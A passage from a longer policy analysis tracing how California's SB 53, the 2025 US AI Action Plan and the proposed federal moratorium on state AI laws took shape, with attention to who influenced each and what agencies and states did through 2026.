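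SB 1047 had already required safety protocols and incident reports, so Wiener did not need the report for those ideas. The report gave him detail, and grounds for trying again with a governor who had said he wanted a law informed by evidence. Wiener may also have been waiting for the US Senate to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, which it did on 1 July.

### What legislators removed

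The committee's July amendments had added annual audits, which its staff presented as carrying out the working group's recommendation on third-party assessment. To give a young industry time to grow, the duty would have started only in 2030. The audits were gone by September. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) lists this among a dozen changes made "to address opposition concerns". The others included:

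- a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million
- an increase in annual revenue from $100 million to $500 million before a company counts as a large developer
- the loss of whistleblower protection for contractors
- confidential summaries for the state, instead of published assessments, of the risks from models that developers use internally

Legislators also narrowed the definition of a critical safety incident. The July version of the bill included any theft of a model's weights, but the law includes only theft that results in death or injury. A similar condition applies to reporting a loss of control over a model, but if the model has deceived the developer in a way that clearly increases the risk of catastrophe, the developer has to report it even if no one is hurt.

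The report had warned against the usual measures of company size, because a small company can build a dangerous model. The law nevertheless reserves most of its duties for companies with over $500 million in revenue. This departs only partly from the report, since Bommasani and colleagues also accept that a revenue test may suit legislators who want to protect start-ups. The law departs more clearly on updating the thresholds. The July bill would have let the attorney general revise who was covered, whereas the law only requires the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature.

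The California Legislature's (2025) summary of the 2 September text also mentions a duty for operators of computing clusters to collect information about their customers. SB 1047 had included such checks. They are not in the committee's July analysis or its list of later cuts, so the line may have been carried over from the older bill by mistake.

It is hard to find out who asked for each cut. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* reports that a legislative committee released no records of direct communication with Wiener's office, citing an optional exemption. Wiener told the newspaper that he could not recall key details of the last-minute changes to the whistleblower provisions. The newspaper also says the bill was weakened by letting companies redact trade secrets, but the 8 July text already allowed this.

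### Why Newsom signed this bill

The Senate passed the final version of SB 53 by 29–8 in 2025, according to LegiScan, close to the 29–9 vote for SB 1047 in 2024. The governor's decision did change, so a good explanation has to account for why Newsom signed SB 53 after vetoing SB 1047.

The report's authority is one explanation. Newsom had said in his veto message that "safety protocols must be adopted", but that he would not settle for a law without an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He then chose the experts himself. After they recommended more transparency and Wiener cited them in support of a bill requiring it, Newsom would have found it awkward to repeat that objection. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* also describes the law as reflecting the group's work.

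That authority had limits. Legislators removed the audits to satisfy opponents, even though committee staff had tied them to the report and delayed them until 2030. When the report conflicted with the industry's objections, legislators usually sided with the industry.

That suggests that the narrower bill was at least as important. Unlike SB 1047, SB 53 neither bans the release of dangerous models nor requires a way to shut them down. A large developer decides how to manage catastrophic risk, publishes its framework and has to follow it. The penalties are also much smaller. For a company that only just counts as large, the maximum is

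$1 million / $500 million = 0.2% of a year's revenue

SB 1047's penalties would instead have risen with the cost of the model.

Some companies also changed their positions. Anthropic, which had given SB 1047 only cautious approval, endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It still preferred a federal standard, but argued that AI was advancing too fast to wait for one, and that the bill would legally require practices that leading companies already followed.

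Changes in the bill explain Anthropic's support better than a change in the company's views does. SB 53 lets companies write their own protocols and gives them 15 days to report most incidents, as Anthropic had asked in 2024. Anthropic endorsed the bill after the September cuts, so its endorsement can't have led Wiener to expand the bill in July, though it may have reassured Newsom.

The rest of the industry changed its position less. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents on 11 September. The state's Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. Committee staff cautioned that some groups might not have had time to respond to the latest text.

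The sponsors had changed too. Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had sponsored SB 1047, also sponsored SB 53, joined by the Secure AI Project. The CAIS Action Fund, whose links to a safety company had caused trouble in 2024, was no longer a sponsor.

Without the report, Newsom would probably still have received a bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute, since the Senate had already passed one unanimously. The duties to publish frameworks and report incidents would have been much less likely to become law in 2025, because the report made them easier for Newsom to accept. The cuts also reduced the burden on companies to a level they could tolerate.

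### The first year in force

The law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the public has learned little from its reporting system. Incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general are exempt from California's public records law. Large developers send the emergency services office summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, but these are also confidential. The state's first anonymised figures on incidents are due on 1 January 2027. Until then, outsiders cannot tell whether a lack of known incidents means that few happened, that companies failed to report them, or that the law's definition of an incident excluded them.

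The published frameworks have been more useful to outsiders. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI disputed that reading of the framework. The group could make the accusation only because the framework was public, and the new law made the alleged breach a legal matter as well as a reputational one. But only the attorney general can bring a case for such a breach, and it is harder to show that a company has broken a vague promise.

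CalCompute is still a plan. The law sets up a consortium of 14 people from universities, labour organisations, public interest groups and the technology field to design the cluster, preferably within the University of California. Their report is also due on 1 January 2027, but even the planning depends on money from the legislature. HAI's research cloud proposal inspired CalCompute, so HAI has a better claim to the idea than the working group does, although Li helped lead both efforts.

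### New York and Illinois

In his signing statement, Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York's RAISE Act only partly followed that blueprint. New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, before Wiener had added safety frameworks to SB 53, so the original version cannot have copied them from his bill. California influenced the later amendments, which Governor Kathy Hochul agreed with legislators before signing the act in December 2025. They brought it much closer to California's law, including the same $500 million revenue test, but New York kept a stricter 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect in January 2027.

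Illinois's SB 315, which became law in July 2026, requires the annual audits that California had dropped. The working group's report may have helped make audits respectable, but Illinois probably didn't get the idea from it. Bommasani and colleagues themselves mention that legislators in Illinois and New York were already considering bills with annual third-party audits in 2025.

### Fathom and SB 813

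California returned to auditing in 2026 with two laws that regulate auditors but still don't require developers to hire one. On 9 September Newsom signed SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, and AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, whose committee had added the audits to SB 53. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

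Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how AB 1405 and SB 813 fit together. Under AB 1405, anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029. Auditors must keep their reports for ten years and may not check their own earlier work. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential, "independent verification organization", for auditors who can show expertise in assessing AI risks. In a lawsuit over harm done by a company's model, the fact that the company had such an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

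Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813, according to a press release it issued after the legislature passed the bill (Fathom, 2026). Self-reports are usually weak evidence, but this one is more credible because sponsorship is a formal role in California and a false claim to it would be easy to expose. The credential is also the part of the two laws most closely tied to Fathom, which had campaigned for bodies of this kind under the same name. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar who reviewed the working group's draft, and Jack Clark of Anthropic had already proposed that governments license private bodies to regulate AI companies, so Fathom did not invent the underlying idea.

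Fathom did not get everything it first sought. An early version of SB 813 would have given developers certified by such a body a legal defence against some lawsuits, a much stronger reason to pay for an audit than the final wording provides. The voluntary credential probably would not have passed without Fathom, but Bauer-Kahan's registry might well have, since she had wanted audits in 2025 and needed trustworthy auditors to carry them out.

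On 18 September, nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom ordered state officials to implement them faster. He also asked for recommendations from national experts by 16 November. The experts were to consider placing credentialed auditors inside frontier AI companies to verify their safety frameworks and risk assessments, and creating a frontier-model "kill switch" that the government could verify. According to Mondaq, they were also to consider extending incident reports to cover loss of control. A year earlier, legislators had restricted those reports and dropped compulsory audits to get SB 53 passed.

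## Public comments and America's AI Action Plan

In February 2025 the Trump administration asked the public what to include in a national plan for AI. It received 10,068 replies and published the plan on 23 July. Many think tanks could find something in the plan that they had recommended. That is weak evidence of influence, because hundreds of organisations had replied and many of them wanted the same things.

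### The request and the replies

President Trump ordered the plan on 23 January 2025 and gave his advisers 180 days to write it. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) led the work. NITRD's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), issued on OSTP's behalf on 6 February, invited comments until 15 March. It had already set the plan's purpose, which was to "sustain and enhance America's AI dominance" and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering companies. Respondents could hope to influence how the plan would pursue that purpose, but they had little chance of changing it.

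The fullest analysis of the replies is *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025) by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that works on innovation policy. IFP used AI to go through every submission, picked out the 721 from organisations and extracted 4,784 recommendations from them. It tagged each recommendation with one or more of 20 topics and grouped those that called for essentially the same action. IFP gives no error rate for the extraction and had submitted comments of its own, but anyone can check the results in its public database.

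About 93% of the replies came from individuals, and about 95% of those individuals, nearly 8,850 people, wrote about AI and copyright. Many of them were worried about artists. The plan does not mention copyright. Organisations wrote most often about standards and regulation, infrastructure, and data. Infrastructure accounted for 1,129 recommendations, compared with 194 on export controls.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) combined close reading with automated text analysis and sorted respondents by their general outlook on AI. Companies broadly supported American leadership and light regulation, though they were "far from monolithic". Civil society groups stressed risk, trust and accountability. The paper appeared before the plan was final, so it does not show which groups' preferences the plan adopted.

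### Who wrote the plan

The plan's introduction names three people, whom CSET lists as its authors: Michael Kratsios, director of OSTP; David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI; and Marco Rubio, the acting national security adviser. Kratsios had also served in the first Trump administration (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025).

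Dean Ball was the plan's "primary staff drafter," according to *Dean Woodley Ball*, a short biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation. He told Lawfare that leading the drafting was a large part of the job he had been offered. He was previously a research fellow at the free-market Mercatus Center. MeriTalk reports that he joined OSTP in mid-April 2025 and left in August to rejoin the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), another think tank. He is also a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of California's SB 813.

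Ball described the work in detail in Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview published soon after he left. He "held the pen", so when agencies wanted conflicting changes, he decided between them. He sent each agency only the passages that concerned it, partly to prevent leaks and partly so that career staff could not comment on everything. Other White House offices saw the whole text about a month before publication, and the agencies saw it only at the end. He also used AI to predict agencies' objections before he sent them anything. This process gave Ball, a former think tank researcher, unusual control over a government-wide document.

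According to Ball, the draft was already about 75% similar to the final version in late April, when he had been at OSTP for only a couple of weeks. He had done most of his research before he joined. He concluded that the White House is a bad place to develop new ideas and that people have to arrive with them "fully baked".

The consultation had closed a month before Ball started, so the comments came early enough to influence the draft. He said that many were very helpful and a small number extremely useful, particularly some specific ones on power for data centres, which helped him learn the subject. Dairy farmers' groups raised points that he would never have thought of, but he did not find enough firm proposals for a section on agriculture. He did not name any organisation whose comments he had used. IFP's analysis of the comments came out on 29 April, too late to affect most of the draft.

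### Twelve recommendations from the Institute for Progress

The Institute for Progress's submission (2025) makes 12 main recommendations. In the table, "adopted" means the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) calls for substantially the same action, and "altered" means it pursues a similar aim in a weaker or different way.

| IFP's recommendation | Closest item in the plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
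| Special zones for huge data centres, with fast permits in return for strict security | Federal land and faster permits, but no such exchange | Altered |
| Prizes for open-source models | None | Ignored |
| Free hosting of American open models on the national research resource | More access to companies' computing and models through the resource | Altered |
| A major research effort, possibly through defence agencies, to explain how models reach their outputs | A programme on this led by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Adopted |
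| Research on tamper-resistant chips and servers | None | Ignored |
| AI tools to prove mathematically that software has no bugs | None | Ignored |
| A pilot high-security data centre run by the Defense Department | Standards for high-security data centres | Altered |
| A national security mission for the US AI Safety Institute | Security testing of frontier models by the institute's successor, CAISI | Adopted |
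| Easier visas and green cards for AI specialists | None | Ignored |
| Looser export limits for chips with features such as geolocation | Explore location checks on chips | Altered |
| Export controls on chips suited to running models, such as Nvidia's H20 | None | Ignored |
| More money and staff for BIS | Help from intelligence agencies and more monitoring abroad, but no money | Altered |

In total, the White House adopted two recommendations, altered five and ignored five. These numbers depend heavily on what counts as one recommendation. Counting each of the five steps in IFP's plan for special zones and each of its 12 immigration measures separately raises the total to 27, of which the White House adopted three, altered five and ignored 19.

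The number of actions in the plan is just as uncertain. The press release, White House (2025), gives it as "over 90". The plan has 103 bullet points, one of which appears twice, and an online index by Curl gives 125 to 150 actions, depending on how one counts those shared between agencies.

The closest match in wording concerns categorical exclusions, which exempt types of project from a full environmental review. IFP noted that agencies "can adopt categorical exclusions issued by other agencies". The plan tells them to "adopt Categorical Exclusions already established by other agencies". But a 2023 law had given agencies that power, and anyone describing it would use much the same words. IFP also found that wider use of these exclusions was a common request in other organisations' submissions.

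One of the two adopted items also has an obvious rival explanation. The Commerce Department had renamed the AI Safety Institute and shifted its focus towards national security in June 2025, before the plan came out.

The best evidence that IFP's ideas reached Ball is his account of turning one down. He told Statecraft that Tim Fist, IFP's director of emerging technology policy, favoured data centres on federal land because the government could attach security conditions to the leases. Ball was more comfortable with IFP's version than with others, but he thought that a future government could write whatever it liked into a lease. He deliberately gave federal land less emphasis than the Biden administration had. His account is more believable because Statecraft's interviewer works at IFP and is a friend of his, which gave him reason to be generous about IFP's influence.

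### How many matches to expect by accident

Suppose that an organisation makes 20 recommendations, and that each has a 40% chance of appearing in the plan anyway because many people already favour it. The expected number of matches with no influence at all is

20 × 0.40 = 8

If the recommendations are independent of one another, the number will fall between 4 and 12 about 96% of the time. An organisation has roughly a 5.7% chance of getting 12 or more. If all 721 organisations had made 20 such recommendations, then

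721 × 0.057 ≈ 41

of them could have shown at least 12 matches out of 20 by luck alone. The organisations with the best scores are also the most likely to publish them.

If each of IFP's 12 recommendations had the same 40% chance of matching without any influence, the expected number of matches would be 4.8. IFP got seven, counting the altered ones. The chance of getting seven or more without influence is about 16%, so the result is unremarkable. However, the 40% is invented, and the recommendations are not really independent, since a drafter who wants faster permits will accept several proposals to speed them up. That makes very high and very low scores more common than the calculation implies.

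A match on an unusual idea would be worth much more. The plan contains a few:

- a financial market for computing power, with spot and forward contracts like those for commodities
- a programme to sequence the genomes of living things on federal land
- long-term agreements to support "Focused-Research Organizations", small teams set up to solve one scientific problem

The first two are not among the common requests that IFP describes. If a March 2025 submission had proposed the genome programme in similar terms, that one match would be better evidence of influence than a dozen matches on permits.

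Samuel Rodriques and Adam Marblestone proposed the third idea, focused research organisations, in a 2020 paper for the Day One Project, a programme of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS explains in *What's Progress and What's Not in the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* that its 2025 comments also drew on the Day One Project. The term "focused research organisation" is distinctive enough to show that an idea published by a think tank reached the plan. But by 2025 most people in American science policy knew the term, so the plan's drafters may not have got it from FAS's comments.

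The consultation's terms made borrowing harder to detect. Respondents had to include a statement that the government could reuse their text "without attribution", and IFP's submission includes it on the first page. Ball would therefore have been allowed to copy a paragraph without recording its source.

### Submissions with other aims

Stanford HAI and two other Stanford centres argued in a joint submission that restrictions on open models would weaken American competitiveness without holding China back. The plan supports open models and lets developers decide whether to release them. This is hard to attribute to Stanford's submission, because 156 recommendations concerned open-source AI and the administration was already hostile to restrictions on AI companies.

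New America, whose submission put more weight on rights, asked the administration to keep what Trump's first term and Biden's had in common. It argued that people will not adopt AI unless they trust it, and that trust depends on systems being safe, effective and fair. It also asked for a commitment to "fairness, openness, and democratic values". The plan instead tells NIST to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework for managing AI risks. New America did partly get what it wanted on openness, but hardly anyone would credit its submission for that, because the administration rejected so much else in it. The same caution should apply to matches between the plan and submissions from organisations that the administration liked.

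Submissions can also resemble one another because their writers coordinated. Before the deadline, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a group that campaigns for human rights and democratic values in AI policy, published ten key recommendations and advice for others planning to comment (CAIDP's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025)). If several groups then made the same request, an official who counted them separately would overestimate how many had come up with it independently.

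### Two claims about where the plan came from

In a response to the plan, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) compared the section on the government's own use of AI with an argument from its submission. FAI had argued that the spread of powerful AI creates risks for institutions, and that these risks are manageable only if the public sector adopts AI as fast as the private sector does. FAI did not claim that it had caused the section, and the similarity would not support such a claim. Organisations made 476 recommendations on government procurement of AI, many of them for faster buying, and the White House budget office had already issued memos loosening Biden's rules on agencies' use of AI.

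FAI has a better claim to influence through Ball, who was there before he entered government. But he and his FAI colleagues probably already agreed on a good deal. If he put a shared view into the plan, FAI may have influenced him years earlier, or it may have taken him on because he held that view.

The R Street Institute's *Trump AI Action Plan Charts Pro-Innovation Path Forward to Beat China* makes a broader claim, calling the plan "the product of" the request for information. The free-market think tank was crediting the consultation as a whole, not itself, but the claim is still too strong. Trump's order set the goal before anyone had commented, Ball had done most of his research before he started the job, and the plan omits the subject of most of the comments. The consultation probably improved some details, especially on electricity.

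Opponents attributed the plan to industry influence. *White House unveils sweeping plan to "win" global AI race through deregulation* (Edwards, 2025) reports critics' complaint that the plan did "Big Tech a big favor", and some of them published a rival "People's AI Action Plan". Companies got much of what they wanted on permits and regulation, but not everything. OpenAI had asked for the freedom to train models on copyrighted material and for federal law to override state AI laws. The plan does not address training on copyrighted material. On state laws, it only steers federal funds away from states with burdensome rules and has a regulator review whether state laws interfere with its work.

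### What agencies had done by late 2026

Getting an idea into the plan did not guarantee that anyone would act on it. Ball called it a "should" document, because it recommends actions to agencies but does not require them. Alongside it, Trump signed three executive orders that do bind agencies, as IAPP points out. They cover ideological bias in the government's AI, permits for data centres, and AI exports.

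The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) checked all 103 actions against public records as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Actions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7 | 7% |
| Partly carried out | 54 | 52% |
| In progress | 9 | 9% |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 | 32% |

"Complete" here means that an agency had produced the document or programme the plan called for, even if the result had not yet achieved anything. Some of the 33 unverifiable actions may be finished but secret, particularly those assigned to intelligence agencies.

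Agencies made the most progress where they could act alone. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the government, set up a system that lets agencies choose among commercial AI tools. However, congressional auditors found that four agencies, including the GSA, were not systematically collecting lessons from their purchases. CAISI has published evaluations of several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro. The National Science Foundation announced a $400 million network of automated laboratories, and in September 2026 it funded the operations centre that the plan proposed for the national research resource.

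Progress was slower where an action depended on companies, construction or foreign governments. The Commerce Department had received 78 applications for its programme to export packages of American AI technology but had not publicly chosen any. The government had not created the market for computing power, though Nvidia and six financial institutions signed preliminary agreements in August 2026 to build something similar. The Wilson Center found no new government-wide system to enforce gene synthesis screening, so the 2024 framework still applied.

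Two data centre projects had entered the faster permitting process, but neither was evidence yet that permits took less time. The Energy Department had selected four federal sites for data centres. It had identified 16 possible sites in April 2025, three months before the plan came out, so it might well have selected the four without the plan.

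## The case for a moratorium on state AI laws

In May 2024 Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, proposed that Congress hold back most new AI rules for a "learning period". A year later the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision on 1 July 2025, and by early December 2026 Congress had still not broadly preempted state AI laws. Thierer's idea reached a vote unusually fast, but large technology companies also wanted preemption, and the House text went further than his proposal in several ways.

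### The learning period and its precedents

When Thierer wrote, state and federal legislators had over 700 AI bills before them. Colorado had just passed a broad AI law, and California's SB 1047 was advancing. Thierer (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Potential to Fuel Economic Growth and Improve Governance*, his testimony to Congress's Joint Economic Committee that June, reprinted the proposal. He wanted Congress to:

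- block any new general-purpose AI regulator
- forbid new licensing schemes
- block open-ended liability for algorithms
- preempt state and local rules that get in the way of a national market

The freeze would have bound the federal government as well as the states. Thierer didn't say how long it should last. Existing civil rights and consumer protection laws would still have applied to AI, and states would have kept some of their traditional powers, including those over education, insurance and law enforcement. During the freeze, federal agencies would have reviewed whether their current rules already dealt with AI or overregulated it.

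He offered two main precedents. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 stopped states from taxing internet access and from imposing multiple or discriminatory taxes on online commerce. The Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004 limited federal regulation of commercial human spaceflight while the industry was young, and those limits expire in 2028.

Neither law is a close precedent for overriding state AI laws. The space law restrains federal regulators, not states. The tax law does override states, but it only reduces their revenue, whereas blocking a state's safety rules may leave people unprotected. The tax law also gives opponents a reason to doubt that a learning period would end. It began as a three-year freeze, as The Washington Times (2024) noted in a piece calling for preemption, and Congress made it permanent in 2016.

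### The argument for preemption

*How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Thierer, 2025) made the case for a moratorium to the House Energy and Commerce Committee on 3 April 2025, partly because complying with many different state laws would be expensive. Legislators across the country had introduced more than 900 AI bills in three months, compared with 743 in all of 2024. The bills had different definitions of "artificial intelligence", "developer" and "deployer". A large company can pay lawyers to sort this out in every state, but a start-up may not be able to. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) gave the example of bills in New York and Illinois that would each have required their own reports and outside audits.

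Another argument was constitutional. Congress has power over interstate commerce, and developers usually sell the same model everywhere, so one strict state can in effect set the rules for the others. Thierer objected to SB 1047 partly because it would have regulated developers outside California. Frazier and Thierer also pointed to the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. But a federal agency still regulated airline safety, and no agency had a similar role for AI, which weakens the comparison.

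Thierer also warned that overregulation would help China overtake the United States. The committee's chairman, Brett Guthrie, had warned the previous week against regulating "like Europe or California regulates".

Other free-market organisations made similar arguments. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute argued that states could easily rewrite a rule about AI to cover any system that did the same job. Dean Ball, who was at the Mercatus Center before he drafted the AI Action Plan, had warned that state bills were importing European regulation, and Thierer cited him. Americans for Tax Reform, an anti-tax group, also used the internet tax precedent. A writer for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, argued that state laws gave Congress an excuse not to act, and that removing this "escape hatch" would force it to legislate. Removing it might equally have made federal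 legislation less likely, since companies that faced no state rules would have had less reason to accept federal ones.

Numbers for the cost of the patchwork are poor. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, which depends on the association's own assumptions about how much faster companies would adopt AI. The same analysis counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted:

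131 / 1,134 ≈ 12%

Counting bills therefore greatly exaggerates the number of laws a company has to follow, though 131 new laws in a year is still a lot.

### From ten years to five to nothing

The Energy and Commerce Committee released its text on 11 May 2025. It would have barred state and local governments for ten years from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems, according to the passage quoted in Consumer Choice Center's *A federal regulatory moratorium on state AI rules*. The definition of an automated decision system could have covered an ordinary credit-scoring formula, because it included any process based on statistical modelling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision.

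States could still have enforced laws that made AI easier to deploy, and laws that treated AI the same as other systems doing comparable work. They could also have charged reasonable fees to cover their costs, as long as the fees treated AI and comparable systems equally.

Republicans put the moratorium in their budget bill because the Senate can pass such a bill with 51 votes, while most legislation needs 60 to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd rule excludes provisions that have no effect on the budget or only an incidental one. The House attached the moratorium to $500 million for modernising the Commerce Department's technology and passed the bill on 22 May.

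In the Senate, Ted Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, tied the moratorium to new money for the federal BEAD broadband programme. A condition on spending has a better chance of surviving the Byrd rule than a plain ban. The Institute for Law & AI thought Cruz's version was still vulnerable, because its wording probably let private parties sue to enforce the moratorium, and such a right isn't a necessary condition of giving a state money.

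Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, objected that Cruz's text would undermine state laws on children's online safety and consumer privacy. At the end of June she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some state laws. The exemptions applied only to laws that placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so a company could have challenged even a child safety law. Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in an amendment to remove the moratorium.

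Opposition to the moratorium was less complete than the 99–1 vote to remove it suggests. Cruz himself voted for removal, according to Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1*, and the only senator who voted against removal, Thom Tillis, opposed the wider budget bill. Once the compromise had collapsed, the moratorium's supporters had little to gain by voting to keep it.

### Who was behind the House text

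| | Thierer's proposals, 2024–25 | House text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Not stated | Ten years |
| Federal rules | New ones frozen too | Unaffected |
| State AI laws | Mainly new ones | New and existing ones |
| Fields left to the states | Education, insurance and law enforcement, among others | None by name |
| General laws | Still apply to AI | Still apply if they treat AI like comparable systems |

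In *Why Both Sides Are Right—and Wrong—About A Moratorium*, the journalist Lichfield (2025) credits Thierer with suggesting the idea first but judges the House text much broader, because Thierer's original proposal addressed only rules for developers. This slightly understates what Thierer wanted, since by April 2025 he was also asking Congress to stop laws against algorithmic discrimination, which affect businesses that use AI as well as those that build it.

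Nothing in the wording shows that the committee's staff borrowed from Thierer. He said that he had floated the idea in 2024 but had written none of the bill's language, according to *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, a news report excerpted on the R Street Institute's website. This is believable because he had an incentive to claim more credit. He also testified for the moratorium at a House hearing, but a week after the committee had approved it.

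Thierer's April comments could have influenced the text, since he sent them to the committee 38 days before it released the text. But the committee had asked for comments on state AI laws, so it was already interested in the subject. Cruz raised a moratorium at a hearing on 8 May, three days before the House text came out, but House staff had probably begun drafting by then. He later said he would put a ten-year version in a bill of his own.

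The change of government mattered more than any paper. In December 2024, after Republicans had won the election but before they took office, Thierer was still criticizing a bipartisan House task force for neglecting the patchwork of state laws. Five months later, Republicans, who agreed with him, controlled both chambers and had a budget bill that they could pass without Democratic votes.

Most of the pressure for the moratorium came from companies. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) describes it as the top priority for large technology companies, including Microsoft and Meta, and reports that White House officials David Sacks and Michael Kratsios backed it. OpenAI had asked for preemption in its comments on the Action Plan. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in the New York Times in June 2025 that a ten-year freeze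 was too blunt.

Without Thierer, Republicans would probably still have tried to preempt state AI laws in 2025. He may have influenced how they tried, because companies had usually asked for a national standard to replace state laws, while he had proposed a freeze on state laws with no federal standard to replace them. But the Byrd rule also gave Republicans a reason to choose a freeze, since a full set of federal AI rules would have been even harder to justify as a budget measure.

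### The opposing case and the votes it moved

Opponents of the moratorium included legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, according to the legal blog Inside Privacy. More than 140 organisations, from universities to labour unions, signed an open letter against the House version. Opponents also included the child safety group Common Sense Media, Encode (the youth group that had co-sponsored SB 1047) and the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

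Opponents of the moratorium mainly objected that Congress would remove protections without providing any. New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, an opinion article, noted that 20 states had laws on deepfakes in election campaigns. Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute denied that state laws formed a burdensome patchwork. Lichfield argued that most state AI laws restrict how people use AI, as a speed limit restricts drivers, and do little to hamper developers. He added that Congress would learn more from 50 states trying different rules than from a freeze.

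Thierer and Chilson replied that general laws already forbid most of the harms. This is a good answer for some harms, such as racial discrimination in hiring, which is illegal whether or not an employer uses AI. It works less well for the duties that California and New York were considering for frontier developers, because no general law makes a company publish its safety framework or report a dangerous incident.

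Rewriting state laws to be neutral would also have been harder than supporters suggested. Frazier and Thierer advised states worried about AI bias in lending to strengthen their discrimination laws "for all automated decision-making systems". But the House text named automated decision systems as one of three things states could not regulate, so a law written that way might still have been blocked.

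The objections that moved Republican senators were more local. Axios (2025) reports that some thought their own states had valuable AI laws, and that others disliked putting popular internet grants at risk. Cruz had tied the moratorium to broadband money to get it past the Byrd rule, which gave rural states a second reason to oppose it. Concern about child safety probably hurt the moratorium most, because it was central to Blackburn's objections and her reversal ended the only compromise on offer.

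Arguments about catastrophic risk seem to have mattered much less. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Cantwell defended state laws on robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars and did not mention frontier models. AI safety groups had helped build the opposition, but senators could vote against the moratorium without sharing those groups' fears.

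The moratorium was also at risk in the House, which had passed the budget bill by a single vote. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said in early June that she had voted for the bill without knowing it contained the moratorium. She said she would vote against the bill if it came back with the moratorium intact.

### The defence bill and the December order

Thierer asked Congress to try again at a House hearing in September 2025. Before Thanksgiving, a House Republican leader suggested putting preemption in the annual defence bill (Schneier on Security, *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, 2025). A draft executive order on preemption then leaked. Congress left preemption out of the defence bill.

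President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for any BEAD money they did not need for building networks. This revived Cruz's idea of using broadband money as leverage, less than six months after the Senate had rejected it. The Action Plan had meanwhile proposed steering federal funds away from states with burdensome rules, so the White House had more immediate sources for the idea than R Street's 2024 paper.

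A president can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, immediately raised this objection and repeated it as the administration tried other methods, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal law already overrides state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that the FTC had no power to preempt state law.

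The administration had more success pressuring states. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate that HB 286, a frontier AI bill by Republican Doug Fiefia, was "unfixable". The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so opposing the White House on this issue evidently didn't ruin his standing with Republican voters. Colorado replaced its AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The lawsuits may have hastened the change, but Governor Jared Polis had been uneasy about the original law since he signed it.

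### The preemption bills of 2026

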